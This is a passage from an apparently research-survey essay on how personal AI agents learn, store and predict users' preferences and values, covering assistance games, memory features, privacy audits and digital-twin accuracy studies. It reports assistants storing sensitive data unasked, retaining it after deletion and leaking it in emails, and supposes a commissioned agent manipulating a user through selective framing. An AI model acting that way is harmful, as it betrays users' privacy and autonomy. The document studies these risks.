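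Their solution is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by placing a block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that the person wants the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in a certain class of games. Whether this assumption suits a personal agent depends on whether users are signalling. A swimming bag by the front door may be a message to the agent, or the user may just not have put it away. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot is easier to steer even if its picture of the user is inaccurate.

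In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for repeated games between a user and an assistant. Over time, the pair's average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have received. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

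The guarantee allows the user's preferences to change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that if preferences do respond to the assistant's actions, there are fundamental limits to what it can learn, which matters if personal agents influence what their users want. The theorem also requires the user to follow a learning algorithm and the assistant to see how well it did after each round, but few users will follow such an algorithm or give feedback every round.

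Personal agents mostly work through language. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with messages as the moves and a written task description as the hidden goal. Such an assistant would benefit from asking a clarifying question early in a conversation, whereas current training mostly rewards each reply on its own.

### Predicting norms from similar users

An agent has no history to learn from when a user is new, but it can learn from other users. Serramia, Criado and Luck propose predicting norms with collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend what similar customers bought. If two people agree on the privacy questions that both have answered, they will probably agree on others, so the agent can use one person's answers to predict the other's without knowing why they agree.

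Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, tested the idea on a survey of 1,737 people who had rated how acceptable it was for a smart assistant to share particular data in particular situations, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (completely acceptable). For each of 347 test participants, the software used about 71 known answers to find at least five similar people, then averaged those people's ratings to predict about 35 hidden answers. The table shows the mean distance between the predicted and real answers. The last column covers the 100 people whose own answers varied most.

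| Method | All test participants | Hardest to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Average of everyone | 1.04 | 1.29 |
| Random guess | 1.61 | 1.88 |

Serramia and colleagues also cite a method by Zhan and colleagues that predicts privacy norms with 70–80% accuracy but requires designers to specify the relevant contexts in advance.

To turn a rating into a norm, the software rescales it to run from −1 to 1 and compares it with two thresholds. A high score becomes a permission and a low score a prohibition. In between, the agent creates no norm and can ask the user. One version of the method moves the thresholds according to how confident the prediction is:

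permit if the score is at least 1 − (2 × confidence) / 3; prohibit if it is at most −1 + confidence / 3.

Confidence depends on how similar the other users are and how much they agree with each other. In the main test, the best measure used only their agreement. If five similar users all rate sharing voice recordings at 4, which becomes 0.5 on the new scale, confidence is 1, the threshold for permission is 0.33, and the agent may share. If the ratings are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 instead, the average is still 0.5, but confidence falls to about 0.68 and the threshold rises to about 0.54, so the agent should ask.

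These formulas produce permissions more readily than prohibitions. At full confidence, a score of 0.4 produces a permission, but a score of −0.4 produces no prohibition. For private data, the reverse would be safer. Serramia, Criado and Luck add that the agent should ask in sensitive situations even when it could make a prediction.

In a separate test, 47 people rated norms that the software had predicted for them alongside random ones. They rated the predicted norms higher on average, but only by about a quarter of the gap between the random norms' average rating and a perfect score. The method also depends on many people having answered questions truthfully, so it reduces the number of questions but does not eliminate them. It does not cover norms specific to one household, such as when Mary should share her location with Paul.

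### How assistants remember conversations

Commercial assistants use a simpler method, which *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes as storing facts or preferences about the user and retrieving them when needed. Typically, the software extracts something from a chat that seems worth keeping, such as "vegetarian" or "prefers short answers", and saves it as a short text. When the user makes a later request, the software loads all the notes or searches for the most relevant ones, then places them in the prompt, the text that the language model reads before replying. The model itself does not change, but two users can get different advice from it because their notes differ.

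Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT stores details about its users and what they look up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto memory" that stores notes on users' preferences and feedback.

Assistants differ in how much of their memory users can see and change, and companies often revise these controls. In 2025, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories that users could read and delete. It could also draw on past chats without listing what it took from them. Deleting a chat did not delete a memory saved from it. Anthropic's Claude wrote a summary of past chats that users could read and edit. Google's Gemini could also use earlier chats, and in January 2026 Google began letting users connect sources such as Gmail and Google Photos. All three offered a temporary or incognito mode that kept a conversation out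 of memory. Users can correct a listed memory more easily than an impression the assistant forms anew each time from hundreds of old chats.

The notes can also obscure where a claim came from. Alpay and Alpay discuss a diarist who is considering joining a church. The archive contains the diarist's own notes, quoted messages and an AI assistant's guesses about what other people intended. Software that summarises all this together may treat a pleasant meal with two missionaries as evidence that the diarist wants to be baptised. Alpay and Alpay propose labelling each record as an observation, quotation, feeling, interpretation, declaration or machine-generated text, and tracking which records derive from which, so that a guess repeated in five summaries still counts as one guess. They also store the user's actual permissions separately, so a diary entry that reads "I should agree" cannot authorise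 anything.

Wu and colleagues consider such memory brittle for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, because it covers only part of the person's life, preferences depend on context, and people are inconsistent. The agent can't tell from a note that the woman "likes swimming" whether to cancel a friend's visit so that she can swim.

### Value profiles in ordinary language

Sorensen and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, try to record the values behind such preferences. One language model reads examples of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values that would explain them. A second model reads only the description and predicts how the person will rate something new. A profile of the woman might read, "She wants to stay healthy and independent, dislikes being told what to do, and puts friends before plans."

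The descriptions preserved more than 70% of the useful information in the original examples and predicted ratings better than demographic data did. These results don't establish how accurately such methods infer a person's values in general. The methods' clearest advantage is that the user can read and correct the profile, as with an explicit model, without having to write it or assign numbers.

A profile can still be plausible but wrong. A model given only data from the woman's Tuesdays might write that she values rest and quiet evenings, and she might accept this if she is slightly ashamed of spending those evenings on the sofa.

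### Agents that emulate their user

The most ambitious proposals would have the agent reproduce the user's judgement as a whole. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes a language model that emulates one person's personality, values and preferences. The essay dismisses the memory of current chatbots as simple notes of facts such as "lives in San Francisco". Because these chatbots' weights stay frozen, a user who spends an hour correcting one may have to make the same corrections again the next day.

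Gwern would instead keep training the model on everything its user writes, including answers to the model's questions. This would cost more than three times as much as ordinary use, and Gwern advises designers to plan for over $1,000 a month. He describes the arrangement as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent can always ask the user before it acts.

Gwern thinks the agent should ask the user questions because passive records soon stop being informative. Most days are alike, and people seldom face the unusual choices that would reveal their deeper preferences. The agent should draft many possible questions, write several answers the user might give to each, and ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. It would ask a lot at first and eventually only a few difficult questions a day. In Gwern's view, an agent that never asks isn't trustworthy. Although this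 proposal relies on extreme inference, it is fairly close to Chen's alignment dialogues, except that the questions are chosen to train a model rather than to repair a readable one.

Gwern planned a first prototype for the summer of 2026, using about a gigabyte of Gwern's writing. It would succeed if it could turn a one-sentence idea into an essay that Gwern would publish without heavy revision. Gwern's proposal includes no results yet, and even a good imitation of someone's writing would be only indirect evidence that the model shares the writer's values.

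Gwern's proposal in *Guardian Angels* depends on the claim that such an agent is trustworthy because it shares its user's values by definition. In the comments on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objects that people's desires conflict, so it is unclear whether the agent of someone addicted to sports betting should look for better odds or help them stop. Another points out that an agent that copies someone's values may not be on their side. If a man wants to be admired, for example, an agent with the same desire might seek admiration for itself. The second objection seems to call for an agent that represents what its user wants without adopting those wants as its own. The first is harder to answer, because even a perfect copy of the user's values would contain the conflict. Gwern says that the agent should help users develop their ideals, but not how it should tell an ideal from a passing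 wish.

Wu and colleagues propose a similar agent, which they call an avatar. Its user model has one part for fairly stable traits, such as values, decision style and attitude to risk, and another for what the user knows and has experienced. In their example, a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. The avatar would first look for a later departure, and would return the decision to the user if neither commitment could move.

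Wu and colleagues describe four levels of delegation. At the lowest, the agent automates small steps while the user does the rest. At the second, it carries out longer tasks but the user makes the key decisions. At the third, it handles routine decisions and the user steps in at a few checkpoints. At the highest, it runs a whole area of the user's life and the user reviews its work afterwards. An agent could have a high level of authority over someone's calendar and a low level over their savings, and the user could withdraw that authority at any time. Wu and colleagues place current products, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, between the second and third levels. Muse, for example, works towards ongoing goals but asks before it sends a message or buys something.

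*Avatar Intelligence* is a research agenda and contains no experiments. Its mathematical objective is to make the user's observed behaviour as probable as possible while keeping the inferred identity consistent across tasks. The consistency condition could help if, for example, the woman walks to work, cooks carefully and keeps her medical appointments, because the most consistent account of her may then include a concern for health that her Tuesdays alone would not show. But the objective does not distinguish between predicting that she will stay on the sofa and arranging it on her behalf.

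## Two cases against copying the user's present preferences

Most designers of personal agents want an accurate record of what the user wants now. Some critics argue that an agent shouldn't act on even a perfect record, because people want things they would reject after a little thought, and their preferences change. Others object to keeping the record at all, since anyone who can read it can use it against the user. These objections conflict, because an agent usually has to know more about users to act on what they would endorse, which makes it harder to protect their privacy.

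### Why preferences may be the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the idea that an AI system serves a person by satisfying their preferences as fully as it can. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons. Someone may prefer a job in her home town because her father is ill, or because she is afraid of interviews. An agent that stored only the ranking could not tell whether to show her jobs elsewhere once her father had recovered.

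Sometimes a user has no complete ranking of preferences for an agent to store. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can compare all their options on one scale when they buy groceries or plan a trip, because they know how to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. An agent can safely learn a numerical score for such narrow tasks. The method fails for an assistant that helps someone for years in many parts of life, because a score learned in one context may not fit another and because the person changes.

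Some of these changes come from learning. A patient who finds out about a medicine's side effects may no longer want it, and an agent can allow for this by aiming at what Gabriel calls informed preferences. But preferences can also drift or adapt to a life with few opportunities, and people sometimes change them on purpose, for instance by practising an art form in order to appreciate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the agent cannot decide which to serve by getting more information.

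They propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role. A tax program, for example, should apply the law correctly whatever total its user would like to see. For a general assistant, they sketch an ideal with four parts:

- It does not assume that it knows what the user wants, or that a preference from one context holds in another.
- When a choice is hard and neither option is clearly better, it helps the user become well informed and stays neutral about the answer.
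- It respects the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating or restricting them.
- It respects other people too, so it may talk an angry user out of harming someone, or refuse to help.

In their view, developers already work this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. These raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, which they can do without personally liking it, although developers usually describe the process as fitting a model to human preferences. A personal agent would still have to learn its user's preferences, but developers would separately train it in how to use them, based on people's judgements of good assistance.

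### Richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) says more about what an agent could store instead. Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin worked on both papers, so the papers' agreement is not independent. Like Gabriel, Edelman and colleagues object that people can make the same choice for very different reasons. Someone who puts career before relationships, for example, may be acting from ambition or from social pressure. Companies have a similar problem, since they measure users' wish for meaningful connection by counting daily active users.

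Edelman and colleagues are just as critical of storing values as plain text, roughly as an assistant's notes or a written value profile do. Text can contain slogans, or suggestions from the model that the user merely accepted. It also gives little guidance in new situations. In their example, an assistant has instructions to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant could give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts, and defend any of these as helpful.

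They recommend "thick" models, which restrict what counts as a value and record how values relate to reasons and to each other. One restriction, also used in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, excludes mere means to an end, such as acquiring wealth. A thick model should also distinguish improvements in someone's values from mere changes. A new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error in an old one or resolves a conflict. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see both as forms of respect for the person she is talking to, and this helps her decide which should come first. An agent with a thick model would ask a user who wants "healthy living" whether she hopes to enjoy being active or to improve her test results.

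Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. Their main example is an earlier study in which a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some participants initially wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. On reflection, they named considerations such as whether she could consult a mentor with more life experience. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. The study suggests that good questions can help people give reasons instead of slogans. It did not test whether an agent that acts on those reasons serves one user better over time.

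### A posting abroad

Suppose the woman who wants to swim on Tuesdays receives an offer of two years' work in Lisbon and asks her agent to write a polite refusal. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates declining at 7 and going at 5. (The numbers in this example are invented.) When the agent asks why, she says she would miss her friends, although the job would give her the independence she has wanted for years. She also dreads finding a flat and filling in forms in Portuguese. Without that dread, she would rate going at 8.

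An agent that served her present preferences would compare 7 for refusing with 5 for going and write the refusal. An agent that served her endorsed values would first ask whether she wants the dread to count. If she says no, going leads by 8 to 7, and the agent should tell her so before it writes anything. But she may say yes because she knows from experience how badly she copes with upheaval, in which case the dread is a reason like any other and the refusal stands.

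Both calculations use the values she has today, and two years in Lisbon might change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that people cannot know beforehand what they will be like and that living through them changes what they care about. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite this as a reason not to anchor people to their current values, since doing so might keep them from the experiences through which values often change.

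They also cite Richard Pettigrew, who argues that when someone's values change over time, a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In a simple version, the agent multiplies each self's rating of an option by that self's weight and adds the results. The two columns below use different future selves because going and staying would change her in different ways.

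| Self | Weight | Declining | Going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past (hoped for a job abroad) | 0.2 | 3 | 8 |
| Present | 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Future (after two years with the choice) | 0.3 | 6 | 9 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Going has the higher total, but the result depends largely on the weights. If the present self has a weight of 0.8 and the past and future selves have 0.1 each, declining wins by 6.5 to 5.7. When the past and future selves share the remaining weight equally, declining wins only if the present self has more than two-thirds of the total weight. The agent cannot learn which weights are right from the woman's messages or calendar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise this difficulty, and add that dividing a person into separate selves ignores the practical unity that makes those selves one person.

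The future ratings are even harder to obtain. If Paul is right, the woman cannot supply them herself. The agent could ask people who have taken similar postings, but many of them may have come to like whatever they ended up with. A high rating from a future self may also reflect how the person changed more than how good the choice was, so joining a sect would rate very well if the sect reliably left its members glad they had joined.

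The assistant Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe would treat this as a hard choice on which it should stay neutral, rather than simply choosing the higher total. It might remind the woman that she once hoped for a job abroad, ask about the dread, and suggest talking to a colleague in Lisbon. If she still wanted to decline, it would write the letter.

### Who decides what a user would endorse

The usual reply is that this invites paternalism, because someone else has to decide what a user who has not yet reflected "would" endorse. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point against economists who try to correct preferences shaped by ignorance or addiction. Deciding what counts as full information or a distorted choice requires a judgement about human flourishing that cannot be derived from the preferences themselves.

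Their own proposal has the same weakness. They want a model to separate values that most people would recognise as legitimate from tastes, fads and addictions, but most people's judgement is a poor guide to an unusual person's values. A designer might also dismiss the woman's dread as noise when it is the most reliable thing she knows about herself.

An agent can also produce the endorsement it is looking for by how it words a question. If it asks, "Do you really want paperwork to decide this?", most people will say no. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation in such conversations. Many people may also dislike these conversations, since most participants in Chen's focus groups disliked it when an agent probed for the values behind a skipped workout.

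Both groups propose safeguards, but neither tests whether they work. Edelman and colleagues want users to be able to inspect and contest the values an agent has stored. They would judge from the user's own standpoint whether a value has improved, and have the agent plan to meet short-term goals without eroding the user's other values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on the assistant's uncertainty and neutrality, and want everyone with a stake in these systems to negotiate the standards for them.

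The safeguards are most convincing when the agent may question a request but not overrule it. Asking about the dread takes the woman a minute, and a refusal is hard to take back. If the agent quietly delayed the letter instead, it would be making the decision for her. Cases are harder when someone cannot give a considered answer at the moment it matters, such as a gambler about to place a bet. He could tell the agent on a calm day to block betting sites for the next month, and the agent would then be following a judgement he had actually made.

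### The case for modelling little

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) tried to anticipate the effects of personalised language models before companies introduced them at scale. They distinguish models that adapt to a user's style from those that retain knowledge about the user and those that adopt the user's values. They expect individuals to gain quicker and more useful answers, more control over the technology and a sense of companionship.

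Many of the risks they list come from the same features. People may come to depend on a very useful assistant, and may confide too much in one that seems to understand them. An assistant that adapts to someone's opinions may also reinforce them. Kirk and colleagues also warn about profiling, citing a system that inferred values from single remarks. Its developers took "I miss my mum" as a sign of benevolence, and a remark about forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity, though many tired parents would not describe themselves that way.

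Kirk and colleagues conclude that personalisation should be limited, and propose three tiers. National or international rules would set limits that nobody could change. Providers could add restrictions or requirements, and users could adjust the model within those limits. A user might ask for blunt answers, or for advice that fits her religion, but could not override a legal prohibition.

Limiting what a model may do is not enough to protect privacy, because stored information can cause harm in other ways. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information violates privacy when it flows beyond the context in which the person shared it. Someone who asks about a cough expects help with the cough. If the assistant records the cough as a lasting trait, it may come up months later in a conversation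 about work. Facts from separate chats also reveal more when combined, since a person's age, town and diagnosis may together identify them. Other people can find the stored profile through a data leak, a stolen password or a shared family device.

### What assistants store about people

Audits of deployed assistants suggest that these concerns are realistic. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 80 ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them. For 96% of these memories, the researchers found no request to remember anything. They searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few requests that were worded differently.

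By their count, 28% of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from specially protected categories, most often health. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains the system not to remember sensitive details unless the user asks. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled the memories and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

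The memories also contained much of the information a value profile would. About 52% described the user's state of mind, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Of these, 73% included desires, which the researchers define to include goals and preferences.

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure measures how many of a memory's words also appeared in the user's history, which included earlier memories, so an earlier guess could count as support for a later one. The overlap with the user's messages in the same conversation was 63%. A language model acting as judge rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as having weak or no support. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the resulting memory was "User likes Nirvana", a reasonable guess but not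 something the user had said.

Zaman and Hoque examined a larger sample, 7,051 memories of 766 users from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The results were similar, as over 95% of the memories were created without an explicit request. They report health information in 41% of the memories, but most of these entries were background details such as age or occupation, and the same analysis rated 82% of all memories as posing no privacy risk.

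About 3.6% of the memories carried a high or extreme risk, for example by linking a diagnosis to a named hospital. The share among ordinary conversations was almost the same, so the figures do not support the paper's claim that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk material. But 3.6% still amounts to more than 250 entries that could do serious harm if misused. The data end in February 2026 and cover an older version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI has since replaced with one that draws on many conversations in the background.

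Users can inspect and delete memories, but these controls may not cover everything an assistant has stored. In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (*FORGETMENOT*, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika by chatting as two invented people and then questioning the assistants about them. The memory visible to users left out about 20% of what the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the information, including details about health and self-harm.

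The assistants also stored more when a user pasted in text that happened to contain a phrase such as "remember this". Copilot stored 25% more and Claude 15% more. In a further test, Gemini wrote emails on the user's behalf and disclosed stored details to the recipient at a rate of 31.9%. The study used only two invented users, so it does not measure how often any of this happens to real people. It does show that editing the visible list does not always correct or erase what an assistant has stored.

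### Using a person's values against them

An agent that understands a user's values but does not serve the user's welfare could use that understanding to deceive or misdirect the user. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) warn of this in *AI and My Values* and call it "weaponized empathy". Without saying anything false, an agent on commission from a relocation company might present the Lisbon posting to the woman entirely in terms of independence and never mention her friends.

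Evidence on whether such tailoring works is mixed. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. But that figure compares a model with people, so it does not isolate the effect of the personal information. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that do isolate it. In one on political issues, tailoring arguments to a person's demographics or initial attitudes had only a small effect. In another, messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more influential, including on how much people were willing to pay.

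Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also ran a trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had summaries of earlier sessions for one group, the results of a long survey about the participant for another, and neither for a third. Participants felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but personalisation did not affect how much closer they felt. It also did not lead them to accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

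Exploratory analyses did find some differences, though these are less certain than the main results. People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions increased their disclosure of personal information faster, although they did not report being more open. They also accepted somewhat more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions. Both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session, perhaps because it seemed intrusive.

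The trial is reassuring about ordinary personalisation over a few days. But its chatbot had no reason to exploit anyone, so the results are weak evidence about what a seller could do with the same information over several years.

### The defaults of an agent that knows nothing

Modelling little about the user also has a drawback, because an agent that knows nothing about its user still has to answer somehow. Kirk and colleagues argue that supposedly general models already fit the preferences of their developers and of the people paid to rate their answers. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". When they wrote, developers typically relied on fewer than 100 raters, many of them in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half of the data. When asked what a wedding looks like, the resulting model gave priority to Western and American customs.

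If the woman asked such an agent whether to go to Lisbon, its answer would depend on how its raters felt about careers and friendship. She would struggle to notice this, because the agent would have no stored profile for her to read and correct.

An agent can avoid the problem when the answer hardly depends on who is asking. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword questions so that they reveal less about the user. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", for instance, becomes a question about strategies for quitting. Over 94% of the reworded questions prevented a system from attributing sensitive information to the user, while keeping the original intent. Rewording works well for general information, but it would not help the woman decide about Lisbon.

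Based on a review of 106 papers, *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent's memory store the user's goals and values as well as past actions. This is nearly the opposite of the view that agents should model little about the user. The paper also includes a duty to prevent unhealthy dependency, for example by removing flattery and language that encourages people to rely on the agent.

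Their recommendation does not require storing everything. To help with the posting, the agent needs a record that the woman values her independence and her friends, and that upheaval is hard for her. She could approve those few statements herself, and the agent would not need to keep her medical questions or years of messages. However, a manipulative seller would want the same statements, so even a short record needs strict limits on who can read it.

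## How accurately agents read a person's values

Researchers usually check an agent's estimate of a person's values against that person's own questionnaire answers, so the check can be no more reliable than those answers. If the woman who wants to swim rates independence at 5 one week and 4 the next, an agent that predicted 4 would be marked wrong the first week and right the second.

### How stable people's own answers are

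In the location-sharing experiment, Kayal and colleagues had participants fill in the pie chart of their general priorities twice in one sitting, before and after the scenarios. The table shows how consistent the two charts were. Cronbach's alpha measures the consistency of the two answers taken together, with 1 as the maximum. The last column converts it into the correlation between the first and second answers, assuming both sets of answers varied equally across people.

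| Value | Cronbach's alpha | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Independence | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Responsibility | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Safety | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Privacy | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Researchers often ask for an alpha of at least 0.7. Kayal and colleagues accepted 0.6 because they had only two measurements, but the alpha for privacy was below 0.6. Participants were playing the role of a parent or an eight-year-old child, though, and eight scenarios about sharing locations may have changed how they thought about privacy. People who describe their own priorities may well answer more consistently.

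Moral choices also vary from day to day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people they analysed each completed three to five sessions within about two weeks, and six of the choices came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were more consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient than when the considerations were balanced. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked the same questions in ten sessions and found that answers on controversial cases changed 10% to 18% of the time.

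These figures limit how accurate any agent can appear. If a person gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and the other 20%, more or less at random, an agent that knew this person perfectly would still predict only 80% of the answers correctly. An agent that just repeated one earlier answer would be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Some of the changes looked like noise, but some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning and consider fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. An agent will therefore tend to be least accurate about users who have not made up their minds, and a "wrong" prediction about them may be an answer they would have given on another day. Everyday priorities may be more stable, since most people have never had to decide who gets a kidney.

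### A month of conversation

Yun and colleagues tested how well a language model can read values from casual conversation. Twenty people, with an average age of 23, chatted with Day, a bot instructed to act like a curious friend. Its instructions did not mention values. On average, each person sent 159 messages over 24 days, about work, friends, food and games. They also completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 values on a six-point scale. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 questions for them, giving a reason for each answer.

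The model chose the person's exact answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The two sets of value scores had a moderate rank correlation of about 0.58. Two people answering at random would agree exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. A model that predicted the same typical answers for everyone would probably score well above chance, but Yun and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

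In the results for individual values, the last column gives weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance.

| Value | Exact answer | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
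| Power through money | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Three-quarters of the time, the model's guess for self-direction in thought was within one point, yet its kappa was almost zero. This is probably because nearly everyone in the group said that forming their own opinions was important, so a high guess was usually close but didn't distinguish one person from another.

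The model also consistently overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think these biases probably came from its training data. A user who keeps her family's customs without talking about them much would be especially likely to get an inaccurate profile.

Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the one based on their own questionnaire and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another thought Koreans like herself tend to choose the middle of a scale, and said she might answer more decisively next time. A third participant had rated caring for nature at 5, while the model gave her a 2. She thought the 2 was fair because she did little to protect nature. The model is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with the questionnaire.

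### Why being convinced is not evidence of accuracy

Yun and colleagues also had a model answer five questions as if it were the participant. Two were general questions, one about wealth and one about community versus individual freedom. The other three were questions the participant would ask a potential friend. Participants saw four unlabelled answers to each question and rated how much each one sounded like them on a scale from 1 to 6. The table shows the mean ratings.

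| What the model used | Wealth | Community | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person's views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

A model given only 19 numbers about a person did nearly as well as one given weeks of their messages. Participants judged opinions and manner together, so the chat-based version also had an advantage from being able to imitate how they wrote, which had little to do with their values. One participant recognised her "exact words". Answers based on random values still scored around the middle of the scale, partly because participants found them pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

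At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but people can come to believe this about AI in general without the model having read their own values correctly. One man had rated the security of his country 5. The model rated it 2, explaining as if it were him that he didn't really think about it, though the subject had never come up in their chats. When he read the explanation, he said it was true. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement. They treat participants' reactions as evidence of how people perceive the model, not of how accurate it is.

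An agent that asks its user to approve a profile can store a mistake as something the user has confirmed. One remedy Yun and colleagues suggest is to ask users what they think before showing them the model's answer.

### Digital twins

Larger studies compare a language model's answers with a person's real ones instead of relying on people's impressions. Researchers give the model information about the person and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. They call such a simulation a digital twin.

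The best-known early example is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for around two hours each. The study became known for its simulations' 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later, not that they were right 85% of the time. By the same measure, simulations based only on demographic facts such as age, sex and race scored about 70%, or 74% according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

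Park and colleagues have since rerun the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the raw scores. The table shows how often each method matched the person's own answers to 150 survey questions.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
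| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the relative measure (59.3 / 79.5), so 85% was only about 10 points better. The new results are stronger. Simulations that used both the interview and the survey closed about two-thirds of the gap between predictions from demographics and people's consistency in their own answers.

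The additional information also improved predictions of personality traits, but not of choices in economic games with real money, such as how much to share with another player. The average error for these choices was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey. When people played again, their own choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21. The simulated players also made more calculating choices than the real ones. This is a serious gap for an agent that would spend money or negotiate for its user, because it would have to predict what the user does when something is at stake.

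### New questions and unusual people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, to create a digital twin of that person. The same people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and attitudes towards hiring algorithms. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people.

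| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

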